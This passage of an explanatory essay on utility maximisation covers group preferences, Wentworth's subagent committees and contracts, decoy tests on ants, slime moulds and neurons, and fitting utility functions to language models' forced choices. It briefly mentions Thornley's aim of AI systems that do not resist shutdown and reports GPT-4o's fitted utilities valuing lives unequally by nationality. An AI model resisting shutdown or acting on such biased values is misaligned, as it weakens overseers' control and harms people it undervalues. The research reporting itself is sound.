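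The theorem also assumes that the group is coherent. It describes the utility function a coherent group would have, but gives no reason to expect the group to have one. The three travellers never vote against something they all want, but as a group they still have cyclic preferences. Similarly, two friends with one spare concert ticket may think it equally good for either to have it, but prefer to toss a coin because that is fairer. If the outcomes are just who gets the ticket, this preference violates Independence, which implies that the toss is as good as giving the ticket to either of them. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind to Harsanyi in 1967.

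The theorem is compatible with Arrow's because it concerns one group with fixed preferences. It doesn't require the weights to follow any rule if those preferences change.

### Different beliefs and incomplete preferences

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities. If members disagree about the probabilities, a coherent group generally can't both respect unanimity and give weight to everyone. In an example adapted from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), a reform would give one politician a utility of 30 in one state of the world and −70 in another, and would do the reverse for her colleague. Keeping the present policy gives both of them 0. If each thinks the state that suits them has a probability of 0.8, each expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so both want it. But under the reform their utilities add up to 30 − 70 = −40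 in either state, so a group that weights them equally must reject it whatever probabilities the group uses. Kurata and Nakamura call this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because the politicians' disagreements over beliefs and tastes cancel out.

Danan and colleagues return to lotteries with known probabilities but drop the requirement that preferences be complete. They represent each member by a set of utility functions that must all agree before the member prefers one lottery to another, much as Nau does for a single chooser. If the group respects unanimity and a technical condition holds, every function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. The technical condition always holds when the members' preferences are complete.

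A group can be more or less decisive than its members. Suppose two collectors each have a preferential gap between the egg and the album, with one utility function that favours the egg and another that favours the album. If they agreed to use only the functions that favour the egg, the pair would have complete preferences. If instead each collector has a definite preference but they disagree, the pair can respect unanimity by ranking only what both rank the same way, which leaves the egg and the album unranked.

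Members' indecision can also cause conflict. Suppose both politicians regard any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 as plausible for each state. Neither can say that the present policy is at least as good as the reform, because some plausible probabilities favour the reform. Kurata and Nakamura examine the principle that if no member ranks one option at least as high as another, the group shouldn't either. In this case, the principle would stop the group from ranking the present policy above a reform that is certain to leave it 40 worse off. They prove that when members' tastes are varied enough, a group that follows the principle can give weight only to a single member, or to members who all assign the same exact probability to each state.

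### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Among groups that respect unanimity, the least decisive is one that switches options only when no member objects. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes such a committee, whose two members are choosing a pizza. One prefers pepperoni to no pepperoni, whatever else is on the pizza, and the other feels the same about mushrooms. Starting from plain cheese, they would agree to add either topping, and then the other. But the first member would veto swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the second would veto the reverse.

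A dealer can't exploit this committee through any series of trades. Each trade the committee accepts leaves every member at least as well off, so no member ends the series worse off than they started. The dealer therefore can't leave the committee with its original pizza and less money, because every member would count that as a loss.

With only these four pizzas, we could give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility and treat the refusal to swap as indifference. That stops working if both members like a little extra cheese. They would then swap a pepperoni pizza for one with extra cheese, but would not swap either for a mushroom pizza, or a mushroom pizza for either. This is a preferential gap, so no utility function fits their choices.

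*Why Subagents?* points out that a large enough committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options. The committee prefers one option to another exactly when all its members do, and the smallest number of members that works is the *order dimension* of the preferences. A complete ranking needs only one member, and the four pizzas need two.

Suppose there are three toppings, and the committee always prefers to add toppings but will never give one up to get others. It will then refuse to swap a pizza with only pepperoni for one with mushroom and onion, so some member must prefer the pepperoni. Similarly, some member must prefer mushroom alone to pepperoni with onion, and some member must prefer onion alone to pepperoni with mushroom. No member can hold two of these preferences. A member who held the first two would rank the pizzas in a cycle: pepperoni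 alone above mushroom with onion, above mushroom alone, above pepperoni with onion, above pepperoni alone. The committee therefore needs three members. By the same argument, a committee choosing among the 1,024 pizzas possible with ten toppings needs ten members.

The order dimension can differ from the number of parts a system actually has. Fifty people with the same tastes behave like a committee of one, and a single indecisive person may behave like a committee of three. Wentworth speculates that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee in most situations. He would bet that a future AI examining a complete map of a brain would find something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to one. The theorem supports only the claim that people can be represented this way, and only if their preferences have no cycles.

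### Markets as committees

Wentworth's main example of a real committee with vetoes is a market, where no one has to accept a trade that makes them worse off. The market's response to an offer can depend on a hidden fact, namely who owns what. A traveller's preferences can depend on a hidden fact in the same way if she prefers New York to Boston when she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York when she has come from Philadelphia. We can describe her consistently by treating "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as separate options.

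*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023), illustrates this with two traders. In a version with simpler numbers, Alice maximises p² × m and Bob maximises p × m², where p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms each of them owns. Suppose someone offers 6 peppers for 3 mushrooms to a market that holds 9 of each. If Alice owns everything, she accepts, because 15² × 6 = 1,350 is more than 9² × 9 = 729. If Bob owns everything, he refuses, because 15 × 6² = 540 is less than 729. The market's total stock is the same in both cases, so no utility function over that stock predicts both answers.

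Soares replied that the market might instead have preferences over who holds which goods. Wentworth answered that it would still pass up sure gains. Suppose someone offers these two trades:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice would veto the first trade and Bob the second. If they accepted both, Alice would be 2 peppers better off and Bob would have what he started with. Soares pointed out that Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more than they started with. He expected capable traders to find an arrangement like this if they could agree on what was fair. Wentworth accepted this as a reason to change his view, and later developed it into a general argument.

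### A contract that completes the ranking

Wentworth and David Lorell set out that argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, where they share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David share a pizza and are sometimes offered a random one in exchange, which they accept only if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John prefers mushroom to anchovy and David prefers anchovy to pepperoni. One of them would therefore veto any swap to or from anchovy. The pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, and so has no utility function, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, while pepperoni would need a higher utility than mushroom.

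John and David can sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, from best to worst, of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Their utilities add up to 8, 5, 4, 3 and 0 in the same order, so their choices fit a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described.

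This contract may leave one of them worse off. Suppose they get one offer each evening, with all five toppings equally likely, and over 60 evenings they start with mushroom on 15 and anchovy on 45. On average, they can swap mushroom for anchovy on 3 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 9. David gains 2 from each swap of the first kind and loses 1 from each of the second, so he loses 9 − 6 = 3 overall and would refuse to sign. John loses 1 from each swap of the first kind and gains 2 from each of the second, so he gains 18 − 3 = 15.

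The solution is to randomise. John gives up his veto unconditionally, but David gives up his only if a random draw, made as soon as they sign, requires it. If they sign a new contract each evening and the probability that David must give up his veto is 1/3, they can expect 3 swaps of each kind, and each gains 3. They have anchovy as often as before, but on average they have pepperoni instead of mushroom three times. Both would gain whatever their exact utilities, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

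If the draw leaves David with his veto, he and John as a group still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, but they now prefer both to mushroom. A utility function can represent these preferences by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same number. For example, counting David's utilities twice and John's once gives totals of 12 for sausage, 7 each for anchovy and pepperoni, 4 for mushroom and 0 for cheese.

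*Why Not Subagents?* generalises the argument to any system that prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences "strongly incomplete". They argue that a randomised contract can always improve them by replacing the less preferred option with the more preferred one some of the time, without changing how often the third occurs. If no such trio exists, we can group options between which the system has no preference and number the groups in order of preference, which gives a utility function. So if no further contract can improve a system's preferences, the system is a utility maximiser. They present this as an intuitive sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

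One reader objected that the randomised contract may miss some gains. Suppose offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni come three times as often as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy. A system that accepts the more common swap with probability 1/3 could be offered both swaps and still miss the pepperoni two times out of three. Wentworth replied that the contract only has to show that strongly incomplete preferences can always be improved, so it doesn't have to be the best one.

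### What the contract requires

The contract has to be enforceable. Once someone offers anchovy for mushroom, John would do better to use his veto, so he benefits from the agreement only if he will carry it out anyway. The ticket holder who planned to refuse a million dollars is in the same position. Another reader suggested that commitments of this kind might rescue Completeness while undermining Independence, since a resolute chooser can avoid sure losses without satisfying Independence. Wentworth said he hadn't studied this. In any case, the argument yields only a ranking of pizzas, which isn't enough to give an expected utility function over lotteries.

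The members also need similar beliefs about which offers will come. Suppose David expects 9 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni, as before, but John expects only 1. Both expect 3 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. If John gives up his veto for certain, he expects to lose 3 and gain at most 2. If he gives it up with a lower probability, David will want to lower his own probability too, and no pair of probabilities appeals to both. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem, but suggest that members with different beliefs might find other deals, such as bets or insurance.

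Even if John and David share the same beliefs, they have to agree on terms. If John gives up his veto for certain, both gain as long as David gives up his with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. John wants that probability to be high and David wants it to be low, so they might never agree. One reader cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a buyer and seller who keep their valuations private can't always be sure of making a mutually beneficial trade unless someone subsidises it. Another noted that members may dislike the process of making deals or the use of random draws. *Why Not Subagents?* concedes that bargaining may break down, but argues that when a market fails to act as one maximiser, a third party could arrange contracts that make everyone better off and take a share of the gains. This is a reason to expect some contracts, but not those that cost more to arrange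 than they bring in.

The hardest dispute is over foresight. Elliott Thornley objected that David and John lose out only because they consider each offer in isolation. If they knew pepperoni was coming, they could accept the anchovy to get it, and wouldn't need a contract. Accepting the anchovy for that reason is the forward-looking counterpart of his policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. If they didn't know about the pepperoni, they would never realise they had missed anything, so they would have no reason to change their preferences.

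Wentworth answered that people can plan ahead without knowing which offers they will get. Thornley replied that if there is a half chance of a later offer of pepperoni, they can treat accepting the anchovy as a lottery over pepperoni and anchovy, and they may have no preference between that lottery and mushroom. Another reader thought this still left them worse off, because refusing the anchovy sometimes means missing the pepperoni and never gets them anything they prefer to what they would have had by accepting. Thornley answered that the lottery isn't clearly better, because they may have no preference between mushroom and anchovy. For example, someone unable to choose between careers in accountancy and music may still be unable to choose if the music option comes with a small chance of the accountancy job at $1 more.

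Thornley's reply succeeds against the claim that every system has to complete its preferences. The argument for contracts is more convincing when something other than the members sets their rules in advance. Wentworth and Lorell admit that it is odd for members to look ahead when they sign but not when they trade, and suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might look ahead for them. Alternatively, members could value each pizza for what they might later trade it for. If vegetarians often offered sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom ones, David and John would value mushroom until the time left to trade began to run out. The contract would then need a policy that changes over time, and the pair would have a utility function over pizzas at particular times.

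A designer may also have reasons to leave gaps in a system's preferences. Thornley wants to use them to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. He adds that completing a preference doesn't always prevent losses. Suppose a system that doesn't look ahead has to choose between A and B. Half the time, giving up A would later have led to something better than A, and half the time, giving up B would have led to something better than B. The system misses an improvement half the time whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin. Wentworth observed that the system also loses nothing by completing its preferences in examples like this. He suspected that such examples depend on a very small set of possible trades, and that a richer environment would usually break the tie.

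Some trades can never happen, though. One reader imagined two people on a desert island waiting for a rescue boat with room for only one. Neither would agree to let the other go, and once one has died, no later trade can compensate that person. Wentworth accepted that his argument may fail if a trade has no chance of happening. The pair could still complete their ranking by adding a preference about the impossible trade, but neither would gain from it.

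In many systems, the parts have no way to negotiate. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth says that no argument will get the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy. Soares agrees that many existing systems are better at avoiding money pumps than at taking sure gains. Where the parts can't make or enforce agreements, any utility function for the whole has to come from something else, such as the way their signals combine.

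## Ant colonies, slime moulds and brains

An ant colony whose nest has broken has to settle on one new home. Biologists can remove a single ant from the colony, offer it the same choice, and compare how consistently the ant and the colony choose.

### The decoy test

The usual test adds a *decoy*, a third option inferior to at least one of the first two. If a chooser prefers A to B, adding a decoy D should not make it choose B. The diner who switched from chicken to steak when frogs' legs appeared on the menu would fail this kind of test.

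Animals often choose differently on different occasions, so researchers have to compare proportions. In a *random utility model*, each choice maximises a utility that varies randomly from one occasion to the next. Whenever B has the highest utility of A, B and a decoy D, it also has a higher utility than A. Adding D can therefore reduce B's share of choices but can't increase it. If half the animals in a group choose B over A, but 65% choose B once D is available too, no random utility model fits both figures. A fall in B's share would be weaker evidence against maximisation, because a decoy that resembles B may take some of B's choices even if every animal is maximising.

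Decoys work on choosers that compare options. Suppose an ant judges three nests by how dark they are inside and how easy their entrances are to defend:

| Nest | Darkness | Entrance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| Decoy | 0 | 3 |

If the ant adds the two scores, A and B tie at 4, with or without the decoy. If it instead compares the nests in pairs, one feature at a time, and counts wins minus losses, A and B still tie when they are the only nests. When the decoy is added, both beat it on darkness, but B draws with it on entrance and A loses. B now finishes with 1 and A with 0, although neither nest has changed.

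### One ant and a whole colony

In 2009, Stephen Pratt and his student Susan Edwards gave this test to colonies of *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an ant whose colonies of 50 to 200 can live inside a nutshell. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the experiment. Nest A had a dark interior but a large entrance, and nest B a small entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies split roughly equally between the two. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest like B with an even brighter interior, but these had no effect.

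This could be a weak result. If 26 colonies choose once each, chance can easily move the share choosing B by ten percentage points, so a modest decoy effect might go unnoticed. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) made a better comparison in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* by giving isolated ants and whole colonies the same choice. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests after experiencing an unattractive decoy, while the colonies kept theirs. Since the decoy swayed single ants, the colonies' consistency is more informative than a random shopper's success in a test that almost everyone passes.

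Pratt's explanation is that a scout in a colony typically knows about only one nest, so she has nothing to compare it with. The better the nest, the sooner she starts leading others to it. Her recruits follow the same rule, so traffic to a better nest grows faster. Once enough ants have gathered there, they carry the rest of the colony in. The colony compares the nests through how fast traffic to each one grows.

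Each scout's rule can be very simple. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) model ants that recruit to a nest if its quality meets their threshold and otherwise keep searching. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, show why it helps if thresholds vary. Suppose ten workers have thresholds from 1 to 10. A nest of quality 7 gets seven acceptances, a nest of quality 4 gets four, and a decoy of quality 2 gets two without affecting the other counts. The number of acceptances is a utility function over nests. These workers avoid the cycle in the three travellers' votes because they judge each nest separately against a fixed standard, instead of comparing two options at a time.

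### A race between nests

Decision time is further evidence of how a chooser decides. A chooser that compares nests should take longer with two nests than with one. If each nest instead attracts ants independently, and the first to attract enough wins, adding a second nest should make the decision faster.

Suppose a colony takes either 60 or 120 minutes to settle in a good nest, and either 100 or 160 minutes to settle in a poor one, each time being equally likely. When only one nest is available, the averages are 90 and 130 minutes. When both are available, the colony chooses the poor nest only if settling there takes 100 minutes and settling in the good one takes 120, which happens a quarter of the time. The average for colonies that choose the poor nest falls from 130 to 100 minutes, because a colony that would need 160 minutes there always settles in the good nest first. The average for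 the good nest falls only from 90 to 80 minutes.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested these predictions on a related species, using nests that differed only in entrance size. Colonies decided faster with two nests than with one, while isolated ants decided more slowly. About 18% of colonies with a choice took the poor nest, and they did so faster than colonies offered only that nest. Colonies' times for choosing the good nest did not differ significantly with or without an alternative. The researchers say that neither model fits perfectly, but the race model fits colonies better and direct comparison fits single ants better.

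A race like this is a random utility model. If we define a nest's utility on each occasion as minus the time it would take to win, the colony always chooses the nest with the highest utility. A decoy can't make A or B more popular unless it changes how fast ants gather at them. This explains how a colony could pass the decoy test even though no ant evaluates all the nests.

Colonies choose better than isolated ants in some conditions and worse in others. Sasaki and colleagues describe earlier work in which isolated ants chose almost at random when the number of nests rose from two to eight, while colonies still chose well. But in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found that isolated ants did better than colonies when the difference between the nests was easy to detect.

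### Why slime moulds fail

An organism with no central chooser can still fail the decoy test. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain, and it finds food by spreading out a network of tendrils. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, used it to test whether only organisms with brains compare options rather than valuing each one separately. They offered starved slime moulds a preferred food and a less preferred one. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, adding a third food that was worse than both made the slime moulds choose the first much more often. If the first food's share of all choices rose, no random utility model over the foods can explain it.

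The important difference from the ants may be that a slime mould's response to one food source depends on the others. *Decision-making without a brain* (Reid, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) found that slime moulds compare the relative quality of options over repeated samples. This could produce a decoy effect. Suppose a slime mould commits to a food only if it is at least 1.5 times as good as the average on offer, and otherwise spreads over several. With foods of quality 8 and 6, the average is 7 and it doesn't commit. Adding a food of quality 1 lowers the average to 5, so the best food is now 1.6 times as good as the average and the slime mould commits to it.

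Ant colonies can show effects like this too. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* treats positive feedback as the key rule of thumb in collective decisions and examines where it works and where it fails. Suppose a colony has 30 scouts, and traffic to a nest starts to grow rapidly only after 12 of them have found it. If the scouts spread evenly over two nests, 15 find each, and traffic to the better nest can grow faster. If they spread evenly over three, only 10 find each, so chance has more influence on which nest's traffic starts to grow rapidly.

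Inconsistency can also begin before any options compete for recruits. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a worm whose preferences among three smells form a cycle. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group of worms with different transitive rankings could produce the same pattern, as the three travellers did, but the researchers ruled this out and traced the cycle to interactions between the smells inside single sensory neurons.

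Biologists disagree about how common such failures are. Accounts of the ant experiments often mention decoy effects in honeybees. But Armand (2026), in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, found that adding unrewarded flowers to one of two equally rewarding clusters did not make bumblebees prefer that cluster, and a review of earlier research found very little support for decoy effects in bees.

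A real failure may also benefit the animal. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal can violate transitivity and fail the decoy test while still getting food as fast as possible. The foods available now may indicate what will be available soon, so an inferior option can provide useful information even if the animal never eats it, just as the diner learned something about the kitchen from the frogs' legs.

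### Neurons that track value

Researchers can test how a single ant chooses a nest. They can't test a neuron alone in this way, but they can record its activity while an animal decides. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, in monkeys choosing between juices.

To interpret such recordings, researchers first infer values from the monkey's choices. Suppose it is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice. If a drop of apple is worth 1, a drop of grape is worth 3. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes the three groups of cells that experiments of this kind have found. Suppose the monkey chooses one drop of grape over two of apple:

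- An *offer value* cell for apple fires at a rate that reflects the 2 that the apple juice is worth, although the monkey didn't choose it.
- A *chosen value* cell reflects the 3 that the grape juice is worth.
- A *chosen juice* cell indicates that the monkey chose grape, regardless of the amount.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found matching groups of cells in mice, although the mouse cells encoded value by location rather than by type of juice. Brain imaging suggests that humans value different kinds of reward on a common scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions whether there is a common scale, cites evidence that part of the same broad region tracks the rate at which each person trades money for looking at attractive faces.

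These findings look like maximising by mechanism, the strongest reading of the claim that a system maximises utility. But the firing rates alone are not a utility function, because an offer value cell adjusts its sensitivity to the range of values on offer. Suppose such cells fire at up to 60 spikes a second, and a monkey values a drop of grape juice at 3 units and a drop of apple juice at 1. If both juices have a maximum value of 6, each unit of value adds 10 spikes a second. If the maximum for apple falls to 3, each unit of apple's value adds 20. One drop of grape would then produce 30 spikes a second and two drops of apple 40, so a monkey that compared only the rates would choose the apple, even though it values the grape more. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range did not change monkeys' preferences, so some later stage of the decision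 must correct for the change in sensitivity.

### Choice without stored values

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not represent value on a common scale, or may not use such a scale for most choices. They pointed out that people can choose by rules of thumb, and that an animal can learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. For example, a monkey might learn by trial and error to take one drop of grape over two of apple, but four drops of apple over one of grape. An observer could summarise these habits as an exchange rate of three drops of apple to one of grape, although nothing in the monkey represents that rate.

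*Representations of Value in the Brain* explains why many neuroscientists expected to find a single scale of value in the brain. Economic models assume such a scale, and consistent choices mathematically require one. The representation theorems don't justify this expectation, because the ants' race between nests also has a utility function, and no individual ant contains it.

A 2019 model by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig goes further for habits. Many researchers treat a habit as a stored estimate of how much reward an action brings in the long run. In Miller and colleagues' model, a habit grows only through repetition. Each action has a strength h between 0 and 1. When the animal takes an action, its strength changes to

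h + α(1 − h),

where α is the speed of learning, and the strength of every other action falls to (1 − α)h. If α is 0.1 and a rat presses the left lever 20 times in a row, the strength of that habit rises from 0 to 0.88. It would rise by the same amount whatever the lever delivered.

The rat's habits can still look like utility maximisation. In this model, a separate process that evaluates outcomes also influences what the rat does. If that process favours the lever that gives more food, the rat presses that lever repeatedly and develops a habit of doing so. Its habits are then stronger for levers that give more food, but they remain even if the food loses its value.

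Experimenters have long used this persistence to identify habits, but it doesn't show whether the animal stores values or only repeats what it has often done. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* explains that on both accounts, animals respond to past rewards rather than current goals. A rat with an out-of-date estimate of a lever's value would also keep pressing it. To separate the two accounts, we could make a rat press two levers equally often, in a balanced order, while one delivers more food, and then test which habit is stronger. A rat that stores values would have a stronger habit for the lever that delivered more food, while a rat that only repeats its actions would have equally strong habits for both.

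Habits may also be more sensitive to outcomes than the standard tests suggest. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, review experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts people or animals to act. Making the reward slightly less attractive, for example by letting them eat their fill of it, did not weaken the cue's effect, but making it very unattractive did. They think this happens because the expected value of controlling a habit affects whether we override it. On that view, value could influence what an animal does even if the habit itself stores no information about value.

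### Separating a common signal from a competition

Recordings can't settle the dispute, because a cell may track value without influencing the choice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) sets out the case for value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex. Some cells there respond to a smell that predicts a particular juice, and they respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The cells therefore respond to more than the smell, but the animal may also have become less attentive or eager. If the response to other juices stayed the same, general tiredness or loss of motivation would be a poor explanation for the weaker response.

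Changing the activity is more informative than recording it. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments showing that offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, argue that the region also helps to compare them. This is good evidence against the view that the signals merely accompany decisions made elsewhere, but weaker evidence for a common scale. If the options competed without a common scale, stimulating the neurons that favour one of them would still change the choice.

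A more precise prediction follows if the brain compares every option on a common scale. Suppose stimulation makes two drops of apple juice as attractive as three would be without it when the alternative is grape juice. The stimulation should then also add one drop's worth of value when the alternative is water or food. The size of the effect could depend on the alternative if different pairs of options compete through different circuits.

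Turning off a brain region has given mixed results so far. When Kuwabara and colleagues inactivated the lateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex in mice, the animals' exchange rates between juices changed erratically and their choices became more variable. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from inactivating the part nearer the middle. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions also contain value signals and that interfering with them influences decisions too. Either a distributed competition or a single signal copied from region to region would explain this. Researchers could distinguish the two by turning off the suspected source and checking whether the other regions still track value.

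Another test is to offer a monkey a new pair of drinks. Suppose it treats one drop of grape as worth three of apple, and one of apple as worth two of water. If it values all three on a common scale, it should treat one drop of grape as worth six of water the first time it faces that choice. A monkey that had learned only what to do with each familiar pair would have to learn the new pair by trial and error. A correct first choice would still leave some doubt, because an animal that learns actions directly may also generalise from similar choices. Combining this test with stimulation would help, since if the monkey uses a common scale, boosting the apple signal should have the same effect on familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

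## Language models whose choices fit a utility function

A language model is a program that continues a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a large amount of writing by many people, then on feedback about its answers. Neither stage explicitly lists how much it should value a kayak or a cure for a disease. But researchers can ask it to choose between such things thousands of times, much as they offer a monkey two juices, and check whether one utility function fits the answers.

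### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In the usual method, the researcher describes two outcomes, labels them A and B, and tells the model to reply with one letter. The model may reply differently if asked again, because it draws each token at random from probabilities it has calculated. Researchers therefore record how often the model chooses each outcome, such as the first outcome 75% of the time, and fit a random utility model to these proportions.

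In a *Thurstonian* model, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%.

A *Bradley–Terry* model gives each outcome a single score θ instead:

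P(x over y) = e^θₓ / (e^θₓ + e^θᵧ).

The Bradley–Terry model makes testable predictions. Suppose a language model chooses a kayak over a parrot 75% of the time, and a parrot over a bicycle 75% of the time. Each choice has odds of 3 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so the language model should choose the kayak over the bicycle with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Researchers find the scores that best match the recorded proportions, then test them on pairs they left out of the fit.

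The connection with random utility is exact for a single question. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, start from the raw score, or *logit*, that a language model calculates for every possible next token. The standard rule for turning logits u into probabilities is

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is a setting called temperature. The rule gives the same probabilities as adding random noise of a certain shape, scaled by τ, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. Any answer to any question therefore fits a random utility model, just as any sequence of twitches fits Shah's utility function. The claim says something about the language model only if the same scores work when we pair an outcome with new alternatives, move it down the list or reword the question.

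### The claim that utilities emerge with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) started most of this research with their claim in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and collected forced choices between pairs of them from 23 language models. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order. A program selected which pairs to ask about next, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility or had appeared in few comparisons. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's answers.

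The fit was better for more capable language models, with capability measured by a standard multiple-choice exam. More capable models also made more decisive choices and had fewer cycles. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. It would be 25% for a model that chose at random with equal probability in each pair, because two of the eight possible results are cycles.

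Comparing a model with random choice is a weak test, because a program that ranked outcomes only by how pleasant their descriptions sounded would also have few cycles. Decisiveness, which Mazeika and colleagues use to measure completeness, is a poor measure of it because a system can be indifferent between all outcomes, like Thornley's rock, and still have complete preferences.

In stricter tests, the researchers fitted utilities both to outcomes and to lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They then compared each lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility. The average error was smaller in more capable models. It was also smaller when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a party's victory in an election with victories by its individual candidates.

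These tests are demanding because the spacing of Thurstonian utilities comes from how consistently a model chooses, while the spacing of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities comes from choices between lotteries, and the two need not agree. A system could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except for occasional slips and still fail these tests if the slips didn't depend on differences in expected utility. A smaller error on these tests is therefore better evidence of structure than a low rate of cycles.

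Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some situations for what they lead to. Suppose one situation leads to a good result 70% of the time and another 20% of the time. If the good result is worth 1 and the alternative 0, the situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. More capable models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit became much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

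Finally, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. So the fitted function predicts more than replies of "A" and "B", but these answers are still about hypothetical choices and don't show what a model would do to get an outcome it ranks highly.

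Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To make this estimate, they fitted the utility of saving N lives in each country with a curve of the form a ln N + b. If two countries' curves both have a = 1 and one is 2.3 higher, then saving one life in the country with the higher curve has about the same utility as saving ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

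### Answering "A" in both orders

When two outcomes are close in utility, many models keep giving the same letter after the researcher swaps the outcomes. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average the answers across both orders, so such a pair counts as 50–50.

"Utility Engineering" argues that when a model answers "A" regardless of the order of the two options, it is expressing indifference that it isn't allowed to state. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when it had to choose between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Averaging the answers over both orders also made the utility models fit much better across many language models.

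A bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern. Suppose being listed first adds 2 to an outcome's score. An outcome that is better by 1 would then win by 3 when listed first and lose by 1 when listed second, so the answer would be "A" both times. An outcome that is better by 5 would win from either position. Averaging the two orders would improve the fit here too, because it cancels the bonus. The better fit is therefore a good reason to average, but it isn't evidence that the model is trying to express anything.

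The car example also doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a preferential gap. If it kept answering "A" in both orders for a wide range of sums, it would have a gap, which would appear as a series of ties after averaging.

The fitted utility function describes an average over different orders of the options, but a user who asks the question once sees only one order, and the answer may depend on it.

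### One ordering or several

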